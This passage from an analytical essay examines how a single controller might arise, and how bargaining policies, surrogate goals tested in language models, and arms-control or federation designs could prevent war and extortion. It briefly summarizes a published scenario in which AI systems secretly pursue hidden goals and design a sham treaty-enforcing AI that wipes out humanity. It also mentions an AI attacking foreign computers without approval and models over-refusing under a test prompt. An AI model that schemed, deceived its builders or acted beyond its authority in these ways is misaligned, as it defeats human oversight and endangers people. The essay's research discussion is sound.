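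*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a single actor could take control of the future on Earth, while settling the solar system, or while settling the galaxy. In the solar system, control depends on who builds solar collectors around the Sun fastest. The collectors power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors, so growth starts slowly and then accelerates. In the post's model, a rival that started four years after the leader's growth took off would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion if the leader had spent $500 million.

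After about 36 years, the leader would have about five times as much energy as the second actor and could destroy it with lasers or missiles. The leader could also build its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the second actor's. The lead might not matter if defense still had the advantage at this point, but everyone would be close together and many important targets would be on predictable orbits.

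Readers of the post challenged parts of this. One argued that rivals with the same technology wouldn't wait even a year to start, because they would know how much they'd lose by delaying. Another thought that rapid growth on Earth might already have put one actor in charge. A third doubted that anyone could build such a system in secret, since it would need a research program larger than Apollo. The post gives only about a 20 percent chance of hiding the project, and not for long.

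If defense takes few resources later, the early competition would be more intense, because everyone would have a reason to reach each galaxy first and keep it. Wiblin expects the allocation of the universe to depend almost entirely on a settlement phase of a few million years, after which little would change hands. Greenblatt worries that a race to launch probes could make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere. A short war at this early stage could decide who holds everything afterward, and the defenses Millidge describes would then protect the winner.

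## Bargaining policies that make threats unprofitable

A rival who can't conquer a well-defended galaxy may still be able to extort its owner, because extortion requires only the power to do harm. Some decision theorists and AI researchers propose bargaining policies that would deter such threats without a single controller. An extorter makes threats because she expects to gain from them, so she has no reason to threaten an agent who predictably leaves her no better off. If enough powerful agents behaved this way, a multipolar future might lose little to threats. The proposals differ mainly in what the target does if someone threatens it anyway.

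### Flat refusal

The simplest policy is never to pay. Alice can spend $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000, but if she knows he will never pay the $1,000 she demands, she has no reason to threaten him.

This protects Bob only if Alice learns about his policy in time. If she has already installed a device that presses the button unless he pays $1,000, refusing costs him $10,000. Baumann's essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering mentions "updateless" agents, who follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything and might therefore ignore evidence that a threat is serious. Being updateless would make Bob's refusal firmer, but it wouldn't stop a device that is already running.

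Refusal also works poorly if Alice can't tell who refuses. She profits from binding threats as long as more than a third of her targets pay, so more than two-thirds would have to refuse to deter her. If pressing the button cost her only $10, more than 99 percent would have to refuse. Until that many refuse, every refuser she threatens loses everything.

People also disagree about what counts as a threat. If two drivers in a game of Chicken never give in to threats, and each sees the other's plan to drive straight as a threat, neither will swerve and they will crash. A burglar with the same rule might see a householder's promise to defend his gold as a threat and ignore it. Refusing threats prevents conflict only among agents who roughly agree on what each is entitled to.

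### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and decision theory, looked for a policy that could handle such disagreements. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he imagines two agents who can read each other's source code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent therefore gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

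Suppose one agent now offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided that the other cooperates in all four. The other agent would get 9 and the proposer 14. Getting 9 is better than getting 8, but an agent known to accept such offers would never receive a better one. Yudkowsky would refuse, but he would accept a bargain that gave him 10 and the other agent 11, because the other agent would then get less than the 12 it could have had from a fair deal. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides end up worse off than under the bargain he considers fair.

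In the discussion that followed, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. In the earlier case, A and B are dividing 100, and A sincerely believes it deserves 64 while B sincerely believes it deserves 40. Under Armstrong's rule A would get 60 and B would get 36, so they would waste 4 instead of going to war. Other readers pointed out that A's claim has no effect on what A gets, so A could raise it to 74, or threaten to, and cut B's share to 26 without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, exaggerating hurts the player who does it. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes his idea by giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

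Yudkowsky later presented a simpler version in a work of fiction, where children learn it by dividing sweets. Suppose one player proposes how to divide 10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer demands 7. If the responder accepted with a probability of 5/7, the proposer would get 5 on average, the same as from a fair offer. So the responder accepts slightly less often than that, and the proposer gets slightly less than a fair offer would bring. The responder still gets about 2.1 on average, rather than the nothing that always refusing would bring.

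| Proposer demands | Responder accepts slightly less often than | Responder's average | Average amount wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The waste occurs even if nobody is trying to exploit anyone. If the proposer sincerely thinks 6 is fair, the responder refuses about one time in six, so on average the two lose a sixth of what they are dividing. Smaller disagreements waste less. When A demands 64 and B thinks A deserves 60, B refuses one time in 16, whereas the commitments in the original example made war certain.

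How much a chance of refusal matters depends partly on how the parties bargain. If each bargain has a one-in-six chance of refusal, parties who settle everything at once have a one-in-six chance of losing everything, while parties who split the matter into many separate bargains will almost certainly lose about a sixth. On linear values the two are equally bad, but on bounded values losing a sixth may reduce the total value very little.

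The same method works for threats. Let D be what the threatener gets if the target gives in, R what she gets if the target refuses and she carries out the threat, and F what she gets if she makes no threat. The target gives in with a probability slightly below (F − R)/(D − R). For Alice, F is $10,000, D is $11,000 and R is $9,500, so Bob pays slightly less than a third of the time. Alice still gains nothing by threatening him. When she does, he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

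In Chicken, suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. The two could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 2 each. If one of them commits to going straight instead, the other swerves about 97 percent of the time, so they crash about 3 percent of the time and the committed driver gets slightly less than 2 on average.

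So the target can usually give in when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the threatener, but must almost always refuse when it would hurt her only a little. If pressing the button cost Alice $10, Bob could pay only 1 percent of the time, which is almost the same as always refusing.

Bob also needs to know what pressing the button would cost Alice. If she convinced him that it would cost her $5,000 when it would really cost $500, he would pay about 83 percent of the time, and she would make $750 per threat on average. If he knows nothing about her costs, the only safe policy is to always refuse.

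Supporters argue that this policy removes the advantage of committing first, because the target responds the same way no matter when it learns of the commitment. DiGiovanni (2026) disputes this in a reply to a reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk. It is irrational to threaten such a target if you know its policy, but Alice, the threatener, may have committed earlier, when she expected Bob, the target, to behave differently. Bob's policy then comes too late to prevent the threat, and he has a two-in-three chance of losing everything.

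### A settlement in which the button is worthless

Yudkowsky's policy requires some idea of a fair outcome, and the standard theory provides a poor one. Under Nash's rule, Alice's button entitles her to $14,750 of the pair's combined $20,000. Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on game theory, designed the ROSE value so that such buttons would be worth nothing. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction", and for two people who can pay each other, the calculation has three steps:

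1. Suppose Alice moves first and Bob then does whatever is best for himself. Alice can pay him to do what is best for the two of them together, and she has to pay him only enough to match what he could get on his own. The most she can be left with, over all the actions open to her, is her extractable surplus.
2. Calculate Bob's extractable surplus in the same way, with Bob moving first.
3. Give each person half of the largest possible joint total, plus half of the amount (which may be negative) by which their surplus exceeds the other's.

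If Alice leaves the button alone, the joint total is $20,000 and Bob can secure $10,000, which leaves $10,000 for her. If she presses it, the joint total falls to $9,500 and Bob can secure nothing, which leaves her $9,500. Her extractable surplus is the larger of these, $10,000. Bob's is also $10,000, so each of them ends up with that amount. Alice gains nothing from the button because pressing it reduces the joint total by at least as much as it reduces what Bob can secure.

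Diffractor proved a general version of this. If every player gains actions that destroy fixed amounts of the others' value, whatever the others do, everyone's ROSE value stays the same. The values also add up to the largest total the players could achieve together, and nobody gets less than they could guarantee alone. With more than two players, the calculation averages over every order in which they could move. A simpler extension that treated the players as two opposing coalitions could leave someone with less than they could get by leaving.

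The proof doesn't cover threats that punish only some of the target's choices. Suppose Bob can plant wheat, which is worth 10 to him and nothing to Alice, or barley, which is worth 4 to each of them. The ROSE value gives Bob 10 and Alice nothing. Now Alice acquires a spray that ruins wheat but not barley. Using it would make barley Bob's best choice, so her extractable surplus rises from 0 to 4. Her ROSE value becomes 2 and Bob's falls to 8. A spray that inflicted a loss of 1,000 on Bob if he planted wheat would bring her no more than 2, so she gains from having the threat but not from making it worse.

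ROSE is also only a proposal about where agents should settle, and nobody has shown that self-interested agents would choose it. Diffractor proved that it is the only rule with certain attractive properties in one special case, where one side can act and the other can only pay. If the parties have no common currency, several ROSE settlements may exist, and the parties would have to bargain over which to use.

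### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make failed threats harmless, while accepting that some threats will still succeed. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

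Suppose Bob hands his affairs to an AI agent and makes it care about preventing Alice from burning $499 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about preventing the loss of Bob's $10,000. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead of pressing the button. This threat would be just as persuasive and would cost her a dollar less to carry out. If the agent pays, Bob loses $1,000, as before. If it refuses, Alice burns $499 and Bob loses nothing. If the agent refuses two threats out of three, Bob's average loss per threat falls from $7,000 to about $333, and Alice is slightly better off too.

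This could make a large difference to the value of the future. In the earlier calculation, executed threats used 1 percent of resources, and the future was worth −0.01 if bads weighed 100 times as much as goods. If the threateners had burned the same resources harmlessly, it would have been worth 0.99.

But the extorters would still get paid, so surrogate goals don't prevent resources from moving to whoever is most willing to threaten. Alice also has to believe that the agent really doesn't want her to burn money. Bob is tempted to let his agent refuse threats to burn money more often, since he has nothing at stake, but if it did, Alice would go back to threatening him with the button.

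*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) discusses the related problem that Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if it takes the same resources as the real one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but this would also change how the agent treats threateners who never noticed the surrogate goal.

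### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to bargaining that leaves nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022 for people who delegate to agents and can't say how likely those agents are to bargain in a given way. Another example is replacing a war with a lottery with the same odds.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether parties who do have such expectations would agree to these improvements. In their example, two people delegate the scheduling of a meeting to AI assistants. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, the third is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing. Each person suspects the other's assistant will yield to one that always insists on its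 user's preferred slot, so each sends an assistant that always insists. They don't meet, even though the assistants can read each other's code, because each person chose an assistant before seeing the other's.

The remedy is a renegotiation program, which first works out what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result would be wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep the original outcome. Here both could propose the third slot and get 1 each.

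The theorems assume that:

- the programs can read each other exactly and recognize a renegotiation program when they meet one
- the programs always finish running
- everyone is certain that nobody will punish a party merely for being willing to renegotiate
- a party that expects to do equally well either way prefers to renegotiate

Each party then does at least as well by using a renegotiation program, and by being willing to accept the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. This payoff is a floor, and insisting on at least that much never prevents the other side from getting a better deal.

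In the earlier example of rivals who commit to incompatible demands, war leaves A with 50 and B with 30. If the outcomes in that table were the only ones possible, the floor would be 52 for A and 32 for B, so they would waste 16 of the 100 they were dividing instead of 20. If war left both with nothing, the same floor would save 84. The guarantee therefore saves the most when war is most destructive, and those wars matter most to the argument for a single controller. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the parties can get stuck at the floor, so it doesn't ensure anything better.

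DiGiovanni's agenda lists several unsolved problems. Agents protected against the costs of conflict might demand more, much as insurance can encourage careless driving, and others might refuse to take part for that reason. This could depend on whether an agent already has a surrogate goal when it sets its demands. If it does, it has something to lose from threats, but if it sets its demands first, expecting the surrogate goal to absorb the harm, it does not. The 2022 theory also compares the new instructions only with telling the delegates to play the original game, so some party might do better with other instructions.

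One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but worries that early mistakes could prevent it. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) that it held a workshop in February on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely.

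### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also has a surrogate version, in which the threatener would instead burn the same amount of its own money, and a pointless version, in which it would do something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

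The aim was to make a model give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the real one. The researchers tried four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing
- a three-step procedure, in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the equivalent real threat, and responds to the translation without seeing the original
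- the same procedure with a model specially trained to translate

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. One check used 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the models had started to care about burning money in general. The three-step procedure changed behavior in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, fine-tuning by about 9, and the simple prompt by a little over 5 if the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 if it didn't.

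The results depended on the model. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it more often refused to answer, while GPT-4 was unaffected. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. All the models were old by the time the paper appeared, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024.

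In early trials, some models almost never gave in to threats, so they would trivially have treated real and surrogate threats alike. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote prompts to correct both tendencies, so they had partly created the behavior they were trying to preserve.

The experiments tested only the target's behavior. No threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal or whether to switch to the harmless threat, and Bob benefits only if the threatener switches. The target model could also only give in or refuse. The researchers point out that a target with other options, such as answering negative advertisements with positive ones, might have no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money.

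### What the policies need from other agents

A target whose policy is known can protect itself by refusing every threat, or enough of them to make threats unprofitable, even if nobody else does. Extorters would then turn to easier targets, so the losses would fall on agents who hadn't adopted such a policy or couldn't make it known. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal alone and has a selfish reason to do so, but the threatener has to notice it. Renegotiation requires both sides to take part.

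Victims who share the same values might also protect each other. Baumann asks what would happen if Alice's button took $1,000 from each of ten people instead of $10,000 from Bob. She could threaten them separately, which might be easier. But if she threatened them all together, each might refuse in the hope that the others would pay. He isn't sure whether dividing the loss among several people would help the victims.

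Some of these policies work even when the parties disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky's does, but it wastes more value the further apart their views are. According to DiGiovanni, safe Pareto improvements don't require agreement about fairness because each side keeps its original demands. ROSE, however, can settle a dispute only if both sides accept the same rule.

These policies all depend on others being able to predict the agent. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld describes games in which each program receives the other's source code before choosing. The simplest way to cooperate in such a game is to cooperate only with an identical program, which fails if the two differ by a single character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to build agents that cooperate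 without identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But a prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious fair result. When there are several, programs may fail to agree even if they can read each other's code, as the scheduling example shows.

Some commitments may need less transparency. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can verify only afterward. They found efficient ways to determine whether such an improvement exists in some settings, but in others the problem is computationally hard.

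None of these policies stops someone who wants to do the harm anyway. If Alice enjoyed ruining Bob enough to spend $500 on it, she would press the button whether or not he paid other people's demands. Paying her to stop would be more like a purchase than giving in to extortion. The policies also do nothing about rivals who fight over territory or race to claim it. Writers disagree about how well the policies would work against acausal threats, in which the parties can't affect each other physically.

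The agent who chooses a bargaining policy may not be the one who suffers from it. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays. Bob can make the threat unprofitable on average by refusing two times in three, but if Alice has already committed to carrying it out, the animals suffer when he refuses.

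## Preventing war and extortion without a single controller

Once Alice has bound herself to mistreat animals, only somebody with the power to stop her can protect them. Stopping her doesn't require running the rest of her life. Police in a democratic country, for example, prevent people from robbing each other but let them spend their own money as they like.

The same division might work for the whole future. One authority could control the use of force while many groups kept pursuing different values, which would prevent most wars and threats without reducing value breadth. This answers the argument for a single controller only if rivals could set up such an authority and it would stay within its limits. Four designs centralize force to different degrees.

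| Design | What it enforces | Who controls it | Losses it would mainly prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified arms treaty | Limits on weapons | Each member controls its own forces | Racing, and wars that start from fear |
| Shared force | A ban on attacks and extortion | The members, by vote | War, and extortion if the force can recognize it and reach it |
| Federation with divided powers | A constitution | Several institutions that can block each other | War and racing among the members |
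| Jointly built AI | The terms of a treaty | Nobody, once it is running | Whatever the treaty forbids |

### Limits on weapons

In the earlier contest for a prize worth 100, A and B each spent 25. If a treaty cut their spending to 5 each, both would still have an even chance of winning, and together they would save 40. Each could then expect a gain of 45. But if A secretly raised its spending to about 17, it could expect a gain of about 60. The treaty will therefore last only if inspectors would notice the extra spending in time for B to respond.

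Arms treaties can also make war less likely by banning weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Such treaties do little about extortion, because threats like Alice's don't need weapons.

Rivals with unequal forces find it hard to agree on limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, China has long resisted nuclear arms control with the United States, arguing that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger arsenals. Britain and France are reluctant for a similar reason. The think tank suggests that China, Russia and the United States could voluntarily keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China probably wouldn't reach even if it loaded every launcher it has. But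 the think tank warns that such a limit could be unstable without formal verification.

Deep cuts also make cheating more valuable. Hiding 50 warheads changes little when two states have 1,000 each, but if both have promised to have none, a state with 50 hidden warheads could dictate terms to the other. A disarmament treaty with poor inspections could therefore produce a single controller.

### The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

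The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It bans most of them from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to admit inspectors. It also commits the nuclear powers among them to pursue disarmament. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Nobody can say how much the treaty contributed to keeping the number low, since alliances and the cost of the weapons also discouraged countries from building them.

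Progress on disarmament has been much weaker. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to SIPRI figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

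Members meet every few years to review the treaty, and they can adopt a final document only if all of them agree. They last did so in 2010 (*NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Russia blocked the 2022 document because it referred to the war in Ukraine, and the 2026 conference failed as the United States and Iran argued over Iran's nuclear program. Goodman observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. The treaty remains in force after a failed conference, although experts cited by Geo News think its legitimacy has suffered.

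Iran's case shows a more serious weakness, which is that the treaty has no force of its own. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has since refused to let inspectors into them. In February 2026, American and Israeli airstrikes began a war that Trump has said was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, according to WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Iran says that its program is civilian and that the attacks broke international law. So two states acted as enforcers on their own judgment, and one of them, Israel, has nuclear weapons and isn't a member of the treaty.

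### A shared force

A body with enough force to defeat any attacker would deal with this weakness if its members agreed on when to use that force. The closest existing institution is the United Nations. Its charter bans both the threat and the use of force, and the Security Council can authorize military action against an aggressor. But the Council has no army of its own, and any of its five permanent members can veto its decisions. None of them vetoed the 1990 resolution authorizing the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine.

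The great powers made a veto in the UN Security Council a condition of joining. Without it, a majority could have turned the Council's power against any of them. But the veto also prevents the Council from acting against the states that could do the most damage. The designers of a future shared force would face the same choice. They could let its strongest members block it, which would leave it unable to restrain them, or deny them a veto, which would give whoever gained control of its decisions a force that no single member could resist.

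If defense in space has the 20-to-1 advantage of the earlier example, the shared force could protect a victim from invasion with few resources by adding to the victim's defenses. But Alice would carry out her threat in her own galaxy, so stopping her would mean invading it, which could use up as many resources as the whole galaxy holds.

Conditions that discourage war would therefore protect extorters too. To stop extortion, the members would probably have to put inspectors or automated police in every settlement before it could defend itself. The inspectors or police would need access to everything that happened there, and anyone who captured the whole network would come close to being a single controller.

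### A federation with divided powers

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney argues that people are in danger both when nothing prevents them from attacking each other and when one authority is so strong that nothing restrains it. He thinks republics can avoid both dangers by dividing power so that each part can check the others.

Deudney's main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system. The states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their militias. The federal government had a small army and divided its authority among Congress, the president and the courts. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous to leave today's states unrestrained, but he recommends binding limits on arms instead of a world state.

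Suppose a federation has ten members with 10 units of force each and a central force of 30, enough to defeat any two members together. If a faction seized the central force and three members joined it, they would have 60 units against the others' 70. The members could save the cost of 90 units by cutting their own forces to 1 each, but whoever seized the central force would then have 30 against their 10. Such a federation is safe from its central force only as long as its members keep paying for their own forces. Those forces also allow members to fight a civil war, as the American states did in 1861.

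The range of values can narrow even if nobody seizes power. In the Forethought essay on compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority could ban activities that it doesn't especially value but that minorities value highly. A federation meant to preserve a range of values would have to limit what majorities can vote on, as bills of rights do.

### An AI that rivals build together

Rivals who wouldn't trust a committee might trust a machine they designed together. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design an AI called Consensus-1, whose main duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries. No later order or retraining can override that duty. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems that design Consensus-1 are secretly pursuing their own goals. The treaty is a sham, and Consensus-1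 eventually wipes out humanity.

If it worked as intended, such a machine would solve the problem of unenforceable promises. It could prevent war and racing, and also extortion if its builders could define extortion. But each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't hidden a loyalty or a flaw in the design, and the terms would have to make sense in circumstances that neither side could foresee. A mistake in the terms would be permanent unless somebody could change them, and whoever could do that would control the machine.

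*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes how a shared AI could come to serve one side. Critch considers two nations deciding whether to build one powerful AI together or compete to build separate ones, and argues that difficult negotiations make competition more likely. Suppose they agree to build it together and weight their interests equally. Critch proves that if they have different beliefs about the world, keeping the weights fixed is generally inefficient, because another plan would look better to both. An efficient plan gives increasing weight to the side whose beliefs better predict what the AI observes.

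For example, suppose every year the machine observes something that A thought 80 percent likely and B thought 60 percent likely. The ratio of A's weight to B's then grows by a third each year, and after ten years A has about 95 percent of the weight. Both sides might accept this plan in advance because each expects its own predictions to be better. If both had linear values and wanted the same resources, the machine would give all the remaining resources to whichever side had more weight, even if the difference was tiny.

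A would then control the machine without having cheated. This can't happen if the two sides share beliefs, and very capable agents with the same evidence might disagree much less than nations do. The sides could also guarantee each other a minimum weight, but they would then give up a plan that both had expected to be better.

### Who would refuse to join

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a lasting legal ban on threats, but they expect superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that trading partners no longer need to trust each other. However, a ban on threats has to bind people who would rather make threats, and a contract binds only those who sign it.

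An extorter would lose income by joining an agreement against extortion, but the other members could often afford to compensate her. When Alice threatened ten people and four of them paid, she made $1,000 and her victims lost $64,000. If they had paid her $2,000 to give up the button, everyone would have been better off. But such payments would encourage others to build buttons. The members could avoid this by agreeing early, before anyone had the means to extort, or by refusing to compensate anyone who acquired them after a certain date.

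Actors who expect to win a struggle for control also have reason to stay out of the agreement. In the earlier bargaining example, A would refuse any settlement that gave it less than half of the prize. If its power were growing, it might do better to wait even if offered half. If A joined and then became more powerful than the other members combined, only its own commitments would hold it to the agreement.

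Others might refuse because of what the law would have to forbid. Alice might mistreat animals as part of farming, with no wish to extort anyone. If the law bans mistreatment only when its purpose is to extract payment, an extorter can open a farm and wait for Bob to offer money to close it. Banning all mistreatment removes this loophole, but then Alice has to farm according to Bob's values. If the law banned every practice that somebody finds terrible, a law meant to control force would also control which values people could act on.

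The members could instead ban only a short list of acts, such as deliberately causing extreme suffering. This would cover many of the most damaging threats, and most groups would give up little by accepting it. Victims with unusual values, such as Bob with his shrines, could still be threatened. Better inspection might help them, since a court that could read an AI agent's reasoning might be able to tell a farmer from an extorter and leave the farmer alone.

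Agents with locust-like values would refuse too, so the others would have to restrain them by force.

Holdouts from a coalition can be a bigger problem for preventing extortion than for preventing arms races. A coalition with 99 percent of all resources could end most arms racing, because the remaining 1 percent would be too little to compete with it. But if bad outcomes count heavily enough relative to good ones, a holdout with that 1 percent could carry out threats that outweigh everything the coalition achieved. An agreement against extortion might therefore have to bind nearly everyone, including those who never consented to it.

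### Where talks on advanced AI stand

No government has proposed a body that could enforce limits on advanced AI, and the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are still at the talking stage. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and neither mentions limits or inspections. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

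Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's aims before a second round in Shenzhen in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides want to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other of serious incidents.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But none of the written statements from the talks mention this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. While in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

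Talks on other military risks have gone a little further. The American and Chinese militaries held working groups in November on crisis communication and unsafe encounters at sea, but have made slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin also declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks.

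The Associated Press reported in September that Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord doesn't bind China or any other government.

These arrangements could prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American officials used the nuclear risk reduction center, a permanent line to Moscow, on September 11, 2001 to assure Russian leaders that the US military alert wasn't aimed at them. A similar channel might help if an AI system attacked foreign computers without its owner's approval, but it would not slow a race or stop a deliberate threat.

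The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting both sides' long-range missiles, so rivals can set up a way to talk well before they agree to limit their weapons. Jointly building an AI to enforce a treaty would require much more trust than a hotline, because each government would have to let the other inspect some of its most advanced systems. Washington restricts which chips Chinese companies may buy, and it has recently tightened the rules on renting them in overseas data centers.

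## Conflict that a single controller would still face

The second premise of the argument is that a single controller would avoid most conflict losses because it would have no rivals. Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to prevent any threat to its supremacy, but it doesn't specify how many resources prevention would take, or whether anyone beyond the singleton's reach could still harm what it cares about. Threats could come from its own officials, its distant colonies, other civilizations or, more speculatively, agents it could never meet.

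### Officials, generals and heirs

Dictators often lose power to people who work for them. Svolik (2012) distinguishes two conflicts that every dictator has to manage, one with the population and one with the elite who help him rule. He found that most dictators who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means, and that insiders organized more than two-thirds of those removals. Coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024, or about three a year, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

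The cause of this conflict is hard to remove. A ruler whose state is too large for his own household to run needs generals, ministers and business leaders, and the power that makes them useful also lets them overthrow him.

A ruler's old age makes this worse, as Kokkonen and Sundell explain in *Delivering Stability* (2014). If he names an heir, the heir has a reason to depose him and becomes more able to do so. If he names nobody, the elite can't count on rewards after his death, so they start preparing for the struggle over the succession. Hereditary monarchies eased the problem by passing the throne to the eldest son, who was young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found fewer depositions where this rule applied. The figures they cite on murdered rulers imply that a king who reigned for 20 years had about a 20 percent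 chance of being murdered in the eleventh century and about a 4 percent chance in the eighteenth.

Succession can also cause war. *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* quotes a later study by the same two researchers, covering 28 states over 800 years. They looked at monarchs who died naturally, to rule out unrest as the cause of the succession, and still found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. The empires of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne all broke up because generals or grandsons fought over them, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) recounts.

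Modern dictatorships seem to handle a ruler's death better. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on a study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87 percent of cases the regime was still in place a year later, a result the study contrasts with what followed coups and other kinds of exit. Kendall-Taylor's *When Dictators Die* concludes that these deaths usually leave the system intact. But a dictator who holds on until he dies has probably already dealt with his most dangerous insiders, so these cases may be unusually calm. A regime can also survive while its aims change. The Chinese Communist Party kept power after Mao died in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had reversed much of Mao's economic policy.

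How much value this would destroy depends on how the insiders fight. A coup that destroys little and replaces one narrow ruler with another who is no worse on average would barely change the expected value of the future. But if a world government splits in two, the halves could fight with the same weapons as any pair of rival states.

Elections, the best-known remedy, let a country change its rulers regularly without bloodshed. A democratic singleton could hold them, but a single controller couldn't, since its decisions would stop following one actor's values as soon as somebody else won.

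### Paying the guards

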